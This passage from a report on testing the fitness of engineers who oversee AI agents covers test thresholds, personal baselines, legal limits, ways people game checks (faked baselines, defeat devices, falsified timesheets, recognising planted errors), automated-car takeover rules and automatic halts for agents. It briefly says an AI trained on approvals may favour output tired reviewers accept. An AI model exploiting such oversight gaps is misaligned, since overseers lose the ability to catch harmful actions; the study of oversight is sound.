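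The rule also shows when a test is useless. If the deletion could cost $20 million, a miss would cost $200,000 on average and F/M would be 0.005. The odds of impairment after a *pass* are 6 to 873, or 0.007, which is still above F/M. Taken literally, the rule means the company should send home even those who pass. The sensible reading is that no result on this test is good enough for one person to approve such a deletion alone, and that the company needs a better test, another approver or a way to undo the action. With these figures, the result should affect the decision only if a miss costs between about 4 and 146 times as much as a wrongful fail.

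These estimates are rough, and the company makes them even though the engineer suffers much of the harm from a wrongful fail. An employer that counts only its own expenses will set F too low and fail too many people.

### Moving the threshold

Most tests give a score, such as a number of lapses, so the company can choose the threshold for failing. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of impaired people caught against the share of fit people failed at every threshold. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve, whereas a better test has a higher curve.

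The table shows four points on one such curve for the same 1,000 shifts. It assumes that the scores of fit and impaired engineers form overlapping bell curves, with a d′ of 2.12.

| Fit people failed | Impaired people caught | Additional fit people failed for each additional impaired person caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 13 (42%) | |
| 29 (3%) | 18 (60%) | 4 |
| 97 (10%) | 24 (80%) | 11 |
| 194 (20%) | 27 (90%) | 32 |

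Each step towards a stricter threshold catches fewer additional impaired engineers for each fit engineer it fails. On the night of the $2 million deletion, a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrongful fail, so it is worth failing 11 more fit engineers to catch another impaired one, but not 32. The company should therefore stop near 10 percent. In general, the best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals F/M, the cost of a wrongful fail divided by the cost of a miss, multiplied by the number of fit people for each impaired one. When impairment is rare, the threshold should be lenient because there are many fit people for each impaired one, unless a miss is very costly.

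A pass or fail result also discards information. In this example, the odds of impairment average 1 to 4 among everyone who fails, but are only about 1 to 20 for someone who barely fails. ExxonMobil instead used three bands when it tried the 3-minute PVT on staff in safety-sensitive jobs. According to *Use of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Assess Alertness/Impairment*, a 2017 slide deck by company physician Steven Lerman, clinicians encouraged people with up to 7 errors to stay alert, considered limits on the work of those with 8 to 11, and strongly considered limits for those with 12 or more.

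The curve a vendor publishes may also be based on people unlike the employer's staff. On the 3-minute test, Basner and colleagues found that the average rise in lapses was 1.49 times its standard deviation in volunteers who stayed awake all night, but only 0.76 times after five nights of four hours in bed. If an employer's main problem is staff who sleep too little all week, a curve based on sleepless volunteers will greatly overstate how well the test detects their impairment.

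### Fixed limits and personal baselines

A fixed limit can be unfair because healthy people differ so much. Iowa's transportation department wanted a roadside test that officers could give to truck drivers who seemed sleepy. Rizzo, Tippin and Aksan (2011), in *Portable Computerized Assessments of Sleepy Drivers in Operational Environments*, tried the 10-minute PVT and six other tests on 46 night and rotating-shift workers, before and after a shift. The typical PVT response slowed from 254 to 284 milliseconds. But the standard deviation between people before the shift was 32 milliseconds, so the ordinary difference between two workers was about as large as the effect of the shift. The researchers concluded that no absolute threshold on any of the tests could identify sleep-impaired drivers.

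An officer at the roadside has never met the driver, but an employer can test the same engineer hundreds of times and compare each score with that person's usual one. In this invented example, both engineers' scores normally vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds:

| | Usual response | Tonight | Fixed limit of 280 ms | Limit of two standard deviations above usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
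| A, who has hardly slept | 220 ms | 255 ms | Pass | Fail |
| B, who is rested | 290 ms | 295 ms | Fail | Pass |

The fixed limit misclassifies both engineers. B, who might be 60, have a mild tremor or take a blood pressure drug that slightly slows reactions, would fail night after night. Fixed limits therefore concentrate wrongful fails on a few people, who are more likely than their colleagues to be older or disabled. A personal baseline spreads the mistakes more evenly but does not remove them. If scores follow a bell curve, a fit person crosses a limit of two standard deviations about 2.3 percent of the time, or four or five times in 200 shifts.

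A baseline also goes out of date. In the Iowa study, practice typically sped up responses by about 50 milliseconds from one session to the next across the set of tests, more than sleepiness slowed them on the PVT. An engineer who improved that much could later be impaired and still match their old baseline. Burns and Hiller-Sturmhöfel (1995), in *Fitness-for-Duty Testing*, therefore recommend adjusting each employee's baseline regularly. Scores can also get worse with repeated testing. On the 30-second phone test that Perzl and colleagues gave mostly to students, average lapses began at about 0.8 and rose by 0.07 with each test, perhaps because people got bored. A baseline from the first few days would wrongly fail some of them by the end of a fortnight. The Iowa workers' lapses did not change noticeably with practice, so how quickly a baseline goes out of date also depends on which score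 is used.

Constantly updating the baseline can hide impairment. If the baseline is an average of the last ten tests, an engineer who sleeps five hours a night for two weeks will gradually lower it, and the software will classify their scores as normal. Updating the baseline only with tests taken after several days off would be safer.

A baseline also doesn't show whether someone's usual state is good enough. An engineer with untreated sleep apnea may be impaired on every shift and never deviate from their baseline. Someone who starts a sedating medicine will probably fail at first, but if the company then resets their baseline, they will pass while just as sedated. A company also needs a minimum standard, which should be based on evidence that people who score below it miss more harmful requests. An engineer who reacts slowly but catches as many harmful requests as anyone else is fit for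 the job.

Even an accurate baseline can't predict how badly a particular night of lost sleep will affect someone, because people differ so much in how they cope with it. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation* (Chua, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) points to strong differences among 160 healthy young adults who were kept awake for at least 24 hours.

### Error rates in real workplaces

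No one appears to have published the sensitivity or specificity of an alertness test in routine use at work. To calculate them, an employer would need an independent, thorough assessment of people who passed as well as those who failed. In the 1,000 shifts above, only 6 of the 879 people who passed were impaired, so assessing 100 of them would find, on average, fewer than one who was impaired.

Employers do publish how often people fail. At the air ambulance operator PHI Health, staff failed 2.1 percent of their tests, which Mollicone and colleagues expected to be rare enough for the company to stand people down each time with little disruption. Even if every fail was a false positive, the specificity would still have been about 98 percent, as long as few staff were impaired. The sensitivity could have been almost anything, although if staff were impaired on 3 percent of occasions, it was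 at most about 70 percent.

Mollicone and colleagues also excluded 3.1 percent of tests as poor data, more than they counted as fails. These included tests with no responses, an average reaction time of more than a second, or more than 30 false starts. Many may have come from people who were interrupted or tapped the screen carelessly, but someone falling asleep could produce the same record. A company that uses such a test has to decide in advance how to treat these results. Asking for an immediate repeat seems better than counting them as passes.

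At ExxonMobil, 95 employees took the PVT during the medical examination their jobs require every two years. Lerman reports in *Use of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) in Fitness For Work Assessments* that three were significantly impaired, a problem the ordinary history and physical examination had not revealed. Clinicians found a cause in each case. Two had fairly simple problems and returned to their usual jobs within days, and the third had serious undiagnosed illnesses and returned after several weeks of treatment.

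All three fails were correct, but with so few cases the true share could be as low as 30 percent. Clinicians who look for a reason why someone did badly on a test will also often find one. Nobody followed up the 92 others to see whether the test had missed anything. The tests also took place at scheduled daytime appointments, which, as Lerman notes, are better suited to finding lasting problems than to detecting the effects of a bad night.

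Laboratory studies can supply error rates, though for volunteers rather than staff. Owen and Sherry, for example, validated AlertMeter on 17 people whom they kept awake for 36 hours. Burns and Hiller-Sturmhöfel propose first checking whether every fitness test can detect measured doses of alcohol, at blood concentrations of 0.05 percent or lower, because researchers understand alcohol's effects better than those of any other drug. A test that misses this much alcohol isn't worth trying at work, but detecting it doesn't guarantee that the test will also detect fatigue or illness.

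### Residues and impairment

A laboratory test can detect a drug almost perfectly and still be a poor check of fitness, because it may detect past use rather than current impairment. Cannabis, like cocaine, leaves a breakdown product in urine long after its effects wear off, for days or, in heavy users, for weeks. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 engineers used cannabis in the past week and one of those 10 is impaired tonight. A flawless urine test would detect residues in all 10, so using it to identify impairment would produce nine false positives.

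Blood tests for THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, reflect impairment more closely but are still unreliable, since frequent users can have high levels without being noticeably impaired. Alcohol is the exception, because its concentration in breath or blood tracks its effects fairly well. In 2024, NHTSA left drugs other than alcohol out of its early plans for cars that detect impaired drivers, citing immature technology and a lack of test protocols.

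Some laws now distinguish drug residues from impairment. Since 2024, California has barred most employers from penalizing workers because a test found non-psychoactive cannabis residues, with exceptions for construction and some federally regulated jobs. Employers there can still act on impairment at work. Residue tests are still useful to employers that want to deter drug use altogether, as nuclear plants do. But a company that wants to know whether an engineer can judge a deletion request tonight should test something closer to that ability.

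Performance tests have the opposite limitation, because they don't identify why someone failed. A manager who treats a fail as a sign of drug use will be wrong about nearly everyone who slept badly or has the flu, and about the fit people who failed by chance.

### What a wrongful fail costs the worker

At a specificity of 90 percent, a fit engineer who works 200 shifts a year will fail about 20 times. If each failure means losing the shift's pay, the engineer loses a tenth of their income. Colleagues who have to cover may come to see the engineer as unreliable or suspect a drinking problem. Lerman lists needless harm to careers and letting an unfit person work as the two main dangers of a wrong decision.

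The engineer may also have to reveal private information to explain a failed check. Someone who fails because of a new epilepsy drug, early pregnancy or depression must either tell a manager why or leave the result unexplained. The company can avoid this by having the engineer talk instead to an occupational health clinician, who tells the manager only whether the engineer is fit and what limits apply.

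Since most fails may be wrong, a company should treat a fail as a reason to investigate further. The engineer should come off the sensitive task at once but keep their pay, and a trained person should assess them within the hour, using more than a repeat of the same test. A better score on a retest doesn't prove that the first result was wrong, because sleepy people can perform well for short periods. Rizzo's team warn that being pulled over by an officer could rouse a sleepy driver enough to perform well for a while. Being retested in front of the boss could also rouse a sleepy engineer.

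Nobody hearing an appeal days later can establish how alert the engineer was at 10 p.m., so the company should keep the raw test responses, the baseline and a note of the device used. The engineer can then show, for instance, that the laptop was slow or that the baseline came from a practice run. A failed test alone should never lead to discipline. Drinking before a shift is misconduct, but the evidence for it has to come from a breath test or a witness.

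Disability law adds protections that a company can't waive. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a US employer may require a medical examination of a current employee only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A breath test for alcohol counts as a medical examination, but a test for illegal drugs does not. Reaction tests are harder to classify. Under guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, the answer depends partly on whether a health professional interprets the result and whether the test measures task performance or a physical response. Having a nurse measure an engineer's pupils looks much more like a medical examination than having the engineer judge ten old requests in a software test.

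Even a non-medical test must be job-related and consistent with business necessity if it tends to screen out disabled people. The employer must also make reasonable accommodations, which might mean a larger target, a different button or, for someone who uses a screen reader, another test. Employers must keep medical results in separate, confidential files. EU law also requires reasonable accommodation, and it forbids rules that, without good reason, put disabled or older workers at a particular disadvantage, as a fixed reaction-time limit easily could.

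Courts can also consider how common impairment is. In 2013, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a ruling against random breath tests at a paper mill, where the employer had pointed to eight alcohol-related incidents in 15 years. Although the mill was a dangerous workplace, those incidents were not enough evidence of a drinking problem to justify random testing.

### Ignored fails and empty posts

Wrongful fails can make oversight less safe too. With 121 fails in 1,000 shifts, a team of eight engineers would have at least one fail on about 64 percent of nights. A manager who has seen that four out of five fails are wrongful will be tempted to let people work anyway, just as people ignore frequent false alarms. If the manager ignores half of all fails, the effective sensitivity drops from 80 to 40 percent, even though the records still show that everyone took the test.

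A manager who sends home every engineer who fails the check, but has no replacement, can do more damage than one who lets them work. Suppose the agent makes one harmful request per shift and carries on unsupervised if nobody is there. A fit engineer catches 80 percent of harmful requests and an impaired one catches 50 percent. Sending the engineer home therefore raises the chance that a harmful request gets through to 100 percent, from 20 percent if the engineer was fit or 50 percent if impaired.

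| Over 1,000 shifts | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| No fitness test | 791 |
| Test, with a fit replacement after every fail | 798 |
| Test, with the post left empty after every fail | 701 |

With replacements, the test prevents about 7 of the 9 additional harmful actions that a perfect test would prevent. Without replacements, 90 more harmful actions get through than if the company had never tested anyone. Even a perfect test would make things worse in that case, because an impaired engineer who catches half of the harmful requests is better than no engineer. The company should therefore arrange for replacements, or make the agent wait, before it starts failing engineers on the test.

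## How people game fitness checks

A fitness check measures something that usually goes with being fit, such as quick reactions or a hand on the steering wheel. An unfit person can sometimes still do these things and pass. Workers may want a pass to keep their pay, managers because they have nobody else to cover the shift, and organizations because they want a record to show a regulator or a court.

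### Workers who want to pass

A personal baseline is easy to manipulate because the worker supplies it. Suppose an engineer normally responds in 240 milliseconds on the reaction test, and the company fails anyone who is more than 30 milliseconds slower than their baseline. If the engineer deliberately responds in about 270 milliseconds while recording the baseline, the limit rises from 270 to 300. The engineer can then be 60 milliseconds slower than normal and still pass. Working a shift slowed the Iowa shift workers' typical response by half that much.

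The best evidence on faked baselines comes from sport. Many American athletes take a computerized test before the season and repeat it after a blow to the head, so those who want to keep playing have a reason to do badly the first time. For *Neuropsychological Testing for Sports-Related Concussion* (2012), Kristi Erdal asked 75 college athletes to fake a poor baseline without getting caught. Only eight succeeded, because the test has built-in checks for implausible results. A reaction test gives fakers fewer chances to make a mistake, because someone who deliberately responds a little slowly every time looks much like someone who is naturally slow.

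A company could base the limit on an engineer's fastest sessions over several weeks, some of them supervised, so that anyone faking a slow baseline would have to be slow in every session. The supervised sessions take a supervisor's time, and an honest engineer who had a few unusually good days would fail more often. Engineers can also practice at home after setting the baseline, so the company should give them plenty of practice beforehand.

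Caffeine is harder to call cheating, because it makes a sleepy person more alert. But an engineer who drinks two cups of coffee at 9:30 p.m. may pass a check at 10 p.m. and be sleepy again by 4 a.m. The body typically clears half a dose of caffeine in about five hours, so around 40 percent would remain at 4 a.m. A second test at a random time during the shift would help, though someone else would have to watch the agent while the engineer takes it.

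If engineers take the test at home, a rested housemate could take it for them. A password doesn't prevent this, because people can share it. Taking the test in front of a colleague prevents it, but remote staff would have to travel. Matching the engineer's face by camera is cheaper, but EU law restricts processing biometric data to identify someone.

The simplest way to defeat a check that relies on self-reports is to say nothing. The European Cockpit Association's *Barometer on Pilot Fatigue* (2012), which summarized surveys of more than 6,000 pilots, reported that only 20 to 30 percent of fatigued pilots would declare themselves unfit or file a report. The true share who would do so could be higher, because the association represents pilots' unions, which wanted stricter limits on flying hours, and tired pilots may have been keener to respond. If the figures are right, 100 declarations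 a year would represent about 330 to 500 cases of fatigue. An airline that began to punish pilots for declaring fatigue would probably see fewer declarations, which could look like a drop in fatigue.

A company can give engineers less reason to hide that they are unfit by still paying those who report it and promising not to discipline them. It would then have to pay for replacements, including some for engineers who only wanted a night off.

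### Cheating on drug tests at nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry has unusually good data on cheating because plants must report the attempts they detect. They caught 1,215 between 2016 and 2019, about 300 a year, according to *Performance Monitoring Program* (Condon, Mirick and colleagues, 2022), an analysis for the NRC. These attempts made up 25 to 28 percent of all drug and alcohol violations each year. The 293 attempts in 2025 that Moltzen describes as a record are fewer than in any of those four years, so either the attempts were counted differently or the record covers a shorter period.

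The rate of detected cheating depended heavily on who took the test and why:

| Reason for the test | Attempts per 10,000 tests of plant employees | Attempts per 10,000 tests of contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.8 | 24 |
| Before gaining access to the plant | 4 | 31 |
| Suspicious behavior ("for cause") | 79 | 243 |

The figure of 79 is based on only four attempts. Condon and colleagues suggest that people tested for cause cheat more because they know the test is coming and want to keep their jobs. They are also more likely to have taken something. Random tests had the lowest rates of cheating, which fits the idea that short notice makes cheating harder, but people in the random pool had already passed a test to get in.

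Contractors made 97 percent of the attempts, and 43 percent of the contractors' attempts took place at a single construction site, for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Plants did not catch any licensed operators cheating. This is reassuring for the control room, but Condon and colleagues warn that a low count can also mean staff have found methods nobody detects.

Most people who cheat on drug tests hand over a sample that is not their own, such as synthetic urine, which they can do because they normally give the sample in a private enclosure. In June 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants use saliva for every kind of drug test, because a collector can watch the person provide it. Plants may currently choose saliva only when the rules call for direct observation, for example because someone seems to be tampering with a urine test.

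Drug use is generally detectable for a shorter time in saliva than in urine, so switching to saliva tests would make it harder to catch someone who took a drug several days earlier. That matters if the aim is to deter all drug use, but much less if an employer wants to know whether someone is fit tonight.

Rules against cheating can also punish honest people. A worker who cannot produce enough urine within three hours must have a medical evaluation within five business days. If they can't get an appointment in time, the plant must treat them as having refused the test and bar them permanently. The NRC proposes to allow ten days when the worker has a good reason for the delay.

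### Devices that imitate a driver's hands

Many cars with partial automation check that the driver is holding the wheel by measuring small turning forces on it. In 2018 a company was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a device that stopped Tesla cars from warning drivers who had let go. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and gave it ten days to certify that it had ended all US marketing and sales, according to the agency's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018).

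The sensor is so easy to fool that banning one product did not solve the problem. China Daily reports that drivers in China can easily buy similar gadgets, and that some wedge a bottle of water into the steering wheel. In one criminal case, a drunk driver named Wang fitted a device that imitated a grip on the wheel, set the car to drive itself and fell asleep in the passenger seat. Police found him after the car stopped in the middle of the road, according to eNCA's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. A court jailed and fined him. In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published the ruling as one of five cases meant to guide other courts, according to China Daily (2026).

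China will also have a mandatory standard for driver assistance from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). News18a describes a draft that requires cars to monitor the driver's state. If drivers took their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road too many times, they would be unable to switch the assistance back on for a set time. A car that checks both hands and eyes is harder to fool with a bottle of water, but it needs a camera and could mistakenly lock out attentive drivers.

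Office workers use similar devices. Bloomberg reported that in 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity. If an engineer had to press a button every few minutes to prove they were awake, a short script could press it for them.

### Drivers who learned the timing of reminders

People can also satisfy an attention check without any device. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If the car's Autopilot system did not detect enough force on the wheel, it flashed a light and displayed a message. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot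 for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, 98 percent of which ended at the first, silent stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The cameras in the car showed that drivers became less attentive, although the second and third rows alone would suggest the opposite. Around first-stage reminders (from ten seconds before to ten seconds after), the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share of time spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a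 reminder ended. They silenced 126 of the reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car made a noise. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that if drivers learn from the system that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds," they will do exactly that.

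The study was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The detailed observations cover only the moments around reminders, so they don't show how attentive drivers were for the rest of the trip. It is also unclear whether the drivers became less safe, because several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one. Drivers also had some reason to treat the sensor's reminders as a nuisance, since they already had a hand on the wheel in about half of the first-stage cases. Mueller and colleagues conclude, somewhat hopefully, that if people learn a system's limits this quickly, stricter safeguards could teach them safer habits.

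A companion study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, found a similar problem among 29 people who drove a Volvo for four weeks. In two of the three groups, drivers using the automation were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel in the second half of the study than in the first. The third group, which drove after an update to the attention reminders, was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout, according to IIHS. This doesn't show that the update failed, because the researchers had also started recruiting people who drove more on highways.

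For someone who oversees an AI agent, the equivalent of the nudge is clicking "I'm still here". A question about what the agent has just done would be harder to answer without looking at the log, but it would take longer to answer, and someone would have to write new questions regularly.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Mitchell and colleagues note that the law applies to records of how people oversee AI agents.

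For example, when nobody scores review time, an engineer who spends 100 seconds on a 400-word request has probably read it. If the company then announces that any approval of such a request in under 90 seconds counts against the engineer, they can open the request, answer an email and click "approve" after 95 seconds. Average review time goes up, and the company can no longer use it to tell who is reading. A minimum time still prevents instant approval, but it also delays engineers who read quickly.

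Engineers can also learn to recognize planted errors. The company may copy them from an old collection written in last year's style, or insert one after every 34 real requests. Suppose an engineer catches 50 percent of real faults but recognizes 60 percent of planted errors as tests. If they catch half of the remaining planted errors, they score 60 + 0.5 × 40, or 80 percent, and look as capable as an engineer who catches 80 percent of real faults.

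Planting errors at random times easily keeps engineers from predicting when they will appear. Removing the clues in the text takes more work, because specialists have to keep writing new errors that match the agent's current style. A company can check whether this has worked by having an outside team plant a few errors of its own. If engineers catch 80 percent of the usual planted errors but only 50 percent of equally difficult ones from the outside team, they have probably learned to recognize the company's tests.

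An AI system trained on people's approvals may likewise come to favor output that tired reviewers accept.

### Managers who need to fill the shift

A manager who has no replacement can defeat a good test by offering another try. Suppose the test fails 80 percent of impaired engineers on each try, and the manager allows up to three tries and counts any pass. If the results are independent, the chance that an impaired engineer passes rises from 20 percent to 49 percent. The records would show a pass for nearly everyone, and none of the passes would be falsified. To prevent this, the company should decide in advance how many retests it allows and keep every result. This limit will keep some fit people off duty because they failed by chance.

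Work-hour limits depend on honest timesheets. US hospitals limit the hours of residents, who are doctors in specialist training, but in a national survey by Brian Drolet and colleagues (2013), *Compliance and Falsification of Duty Hours*, more than 40 percent of residents said they had falsely reported their hours. Even if nobody orders them to, residents share the hospital's interest in hiding extra hours, because a program that breaks the limits can lose its accreditation, which would damage their careers.

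An AI company could compare timesheets with log-ins and call records. This would reveal a manager who regularly rounds 14-hour shifts down to 12, but it would miss work done on a private phone and add to the surveillance of staff. Waivers need a different safeguard, because a manager can grant them openly but too often. Someone whose project doesn't depend on the shift should approve them, and senior managers should see how many each team uses.

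Independent assessors can resist this pressure, but they cost money, and an organization may cut them when nothing has gone wrong for a while. The American Nuclear Society reports that routine security inspections would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170 under the overhaul that retired the NRC's separate fitness-for-duty inspection procedure. The NRC also proposes that plants stop auditing their drug-testing laboratories every year, which it considers redundant because government experts already inspect each laboratory twice a year. That is a reasonable argument for dropping the audits, as long as the other checks remain independent and thorough.

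### Checks that organizations keep for the paperwork

An organization can benefit from a check that doesn't work, even if no individual cheats. If every engineer passes a 30-second test before every shift, the company can show an auditor thousands of passes. It has little reason to find out whether an engineer who hadn't slept would also pass, because a better test would cost more and leave shifts unfilled.

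Blind samples, like those that nuclear plants send their laboratories, are the best defense because they test the check itself. The NRC explains that a fault in one laboratory usually affects many plants, because the industry relies on only a few laboratories. It now proposes to reduce the minimum for the first 90 days with a new laboratory from 30 samples to 10, already the minimum for every later quarter. The agency says ten are enough to expose poor work.

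An AI company could do something similar with ten volunteers who have stayed awake all night. If a vendor claims that its test detects 80 percent of such people, about eight should fail. If only two fail, the claim is almost certainly wrong for these volunteers, because a test with that detection rate would catch two or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 trials. The company would have to pay the volunteers, keep them away from real oversight work and get them home safely. It should also decide beforehand what result would make it drop the test, and the trial should be run by someone outside the team that bought the test.

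### Keeping safety data out of performance reviews

Many of these problems would shrink if failing a check did not harm a person's career. Some of the strongest evidence that such protection makes people more honest comes from Danish air traffic control. A 2001 law gave controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment when they reported their own mistakes, with exceptions such as negligence caused by substance abuse. The next year Naviair, the national air traffic control company, received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a report by an international group of aviation safety specialists. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The group attributes this rise to earlier under-reporting rather than more dangerous flying.

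The increase is too large to be due to chance. But the law also made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for not reporting, so the figures don't isolate the effect of immunity. They also concern reports of mistakes, and admitting a mistake is different from taking a reaction test. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same fitness check with and without consequences for the worker's career.

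Evidence from airport screening suggests that some checks still work when low scores have consequences. Buser and colleagues found that screeners' scores for spotting planted threats predicted their results in covert tests, even though low scorers had to retrain. Screeners can't easily pretend to see a gun they have missed, but engineers have far more control over the baseline they record and whether they admit to being tired. Protection from punishment should therefore matter most for baselines and self-declarations.

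Employers can also easily break promises of protection. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers can take data collected to support oversight and use it to judge performance. An occupational health service or an outside firm could hold the individual results and tell managers only the team averages and whether each person can work that shift. Managers would then find it harder to notice that one engineer fails every Monday, so whoever holds the data would have to look for such patterns and follow up. In a team of three, even an average could reveal who did badly, so a small company might have to combine results over several months before sharing them.

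## What to do when an overseer is not fit

Before introducing any check, a company has to decide what the agent may do after an overseer fails it and who will answer the agent's requests. If an engineer fails a reaction test at 10 p.m. and the agent keeps sending them requests, the company has a record of the failure but is no safer. If the company sends the engineer home and leaves the agent running alone, it may make matters worse.

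### How an automated car responds to an absent driver

Car regulators have worked out such a plan in detail. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver can do something else in the meantime, such as watch a film on the car's screen, but must be available to take over. The regulation prescribes these steps:

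1. The system switches on only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available. To count drivers as available, the car needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls.
2. If it has fewer than two, it warns the driver immediately. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds without a suitable reaction, the car requests a takeover. It also does so if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
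3. The request consists of a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and any film on the car's screen stops. Within 4 seconds the request must become more insistent.
4. The car keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but normally it may not stop.
5. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
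6. The system then turns itself off, and the driver can't use it again without restarting the engine.

Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers. If the manufacturer uses all the time allowed for the first two steps, the car could take 45 seconds to request a takeover and would begin to stop after 55 seconds at the earliest. Braking at 4 meters per second squared, normally the upper limit for this maneuver, would take another 9 seconds and about 160 meters. This delay is acceptable only because the car can drive itself in the meantime. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

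The car also checks the driver during the takeover. If the driver responds to the request only by grabbing the wheel, the car keeps control until it has confirmed that they are attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road ahead. This check is very quick, and the driver can still override the system by deliberately steering or braking.

An AI company could copy two features of this design. The consequences of failing follow automatically, so no manager can waive them to keep the car moving, and the final step works even if no human responds. The signs of availability are less worth copying. Blinking and head movement show that somebody is awake in the seat, but a drunk driver does both, so these signs don't show that the driver is fit for duty.

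### How long people need to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average driver response times to takeover requests from 129 studies, nearly all of which used driving simulators. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already practiced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

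*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an overall average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Individuals also vary widely. In a simulator study of 26 people at 70 miles per hour, described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent (Claims Journal, 2017). The researchers told designers to allow for the whole range, since a system built for the average driver would fail the slow ones.

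These times measure when drivers first act, but drivers can take longer to understand the situation. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* cites studies in which drivers took 3 to 20 seconds to regain enough awareness. A fast response also doesn't show that a driver is fit. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which drivers woken from deeper sleep made more driving errors than drivers who were already awake, although their takeover times were not significantly longer. Likewise, an on-call engineer could answer a pager in seconds and still be unfit to judge the request.

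Liang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time than they need to respond:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

In the experiments compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers could use this buffer, more than two-thirds of the budget, to steady the car and work out what to do. But a longer budget isn't always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

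### A time budget for an AI agent

Reading a deletion plan takes much longer than grabbing a steering wheel, so the driving figures don't carry over to AI agents. The budget does, with more steps in it:

time before harm > noticing + fitness check + briefing + decision + action

Suppose an agent has production access, meaning it can change the live systems that customers use. One night, the disk that holds an online shop's orders will be full in 20 minutes, and the agent asks to delete old log files to make room. On another night, a faulty script the agent started is overwriting customers' addresses, and the errors will reach the only backup in 30 seconds. The times below are invented for illustration.

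| Step | Full disk (20 minutes) | Faulty script (30 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 1 minute | 8 seconds |
| Take a reaction test | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Get a briefing | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Decide | 4 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Act | 1 minute | 2 seconds |
| Total | 14 minutes | 3 minutes 25 seconds |
| Total without the test | 11 minutes | 25 seconds |

When the disk is filling up, the engineer has time for the test and 6 minutes to spare. An engineer who fails the test will have used 4 minutes. If the company then calls a relief overseer, who takes 2 minutes to answer and goes through the same test, briefing, decision and action, the relief overseer will finish at 19 minutes, just in time. If the first engineer repeats the 3-minute test before anyone calls for relief, the relief overseer will finish at 22 minutes, which is too late. The company should therefore call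 for relief as soon as the engineer fails. It also needs a default action in case nobody fit answers. In this example, the shop could stop taking orders, which would lose sales but not destroy anything.

The faulty script leaves no time for a reaction test, and even without one the engineer has only 5 seconds to spare. An engineer who takes 15 seconds to notice the alert instead of 8 will be too late. Checks earlier in the shift can make it more likely that the engineer is fit, but the company shouldn't rely on the engineer's speed. It needs an automatic halt, such as one that stops any script changing more than 100 addresses a second. The engineer should also have a stop button that works without any check.

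Once the script has stopped, someone has to decide whether to restart it. That decision can usually wait, so there is time to check that person's fitness first, even though the check couldn't come before the halt.

Some systems have no overseer to hand over to. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles take effect in January 2027. They require manufacturers to carry out rigorous testing, audited safety management and continuous monitoring. If an AI agent can do irreversible damage faster than anyone can respond, its developer likewise has to show that the system is safe without a person stepping in at the last second.

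### Pausing the agent or narrowing its permissions

When an overseer fails a check and the agent's work can't simply continue, a company has several options.

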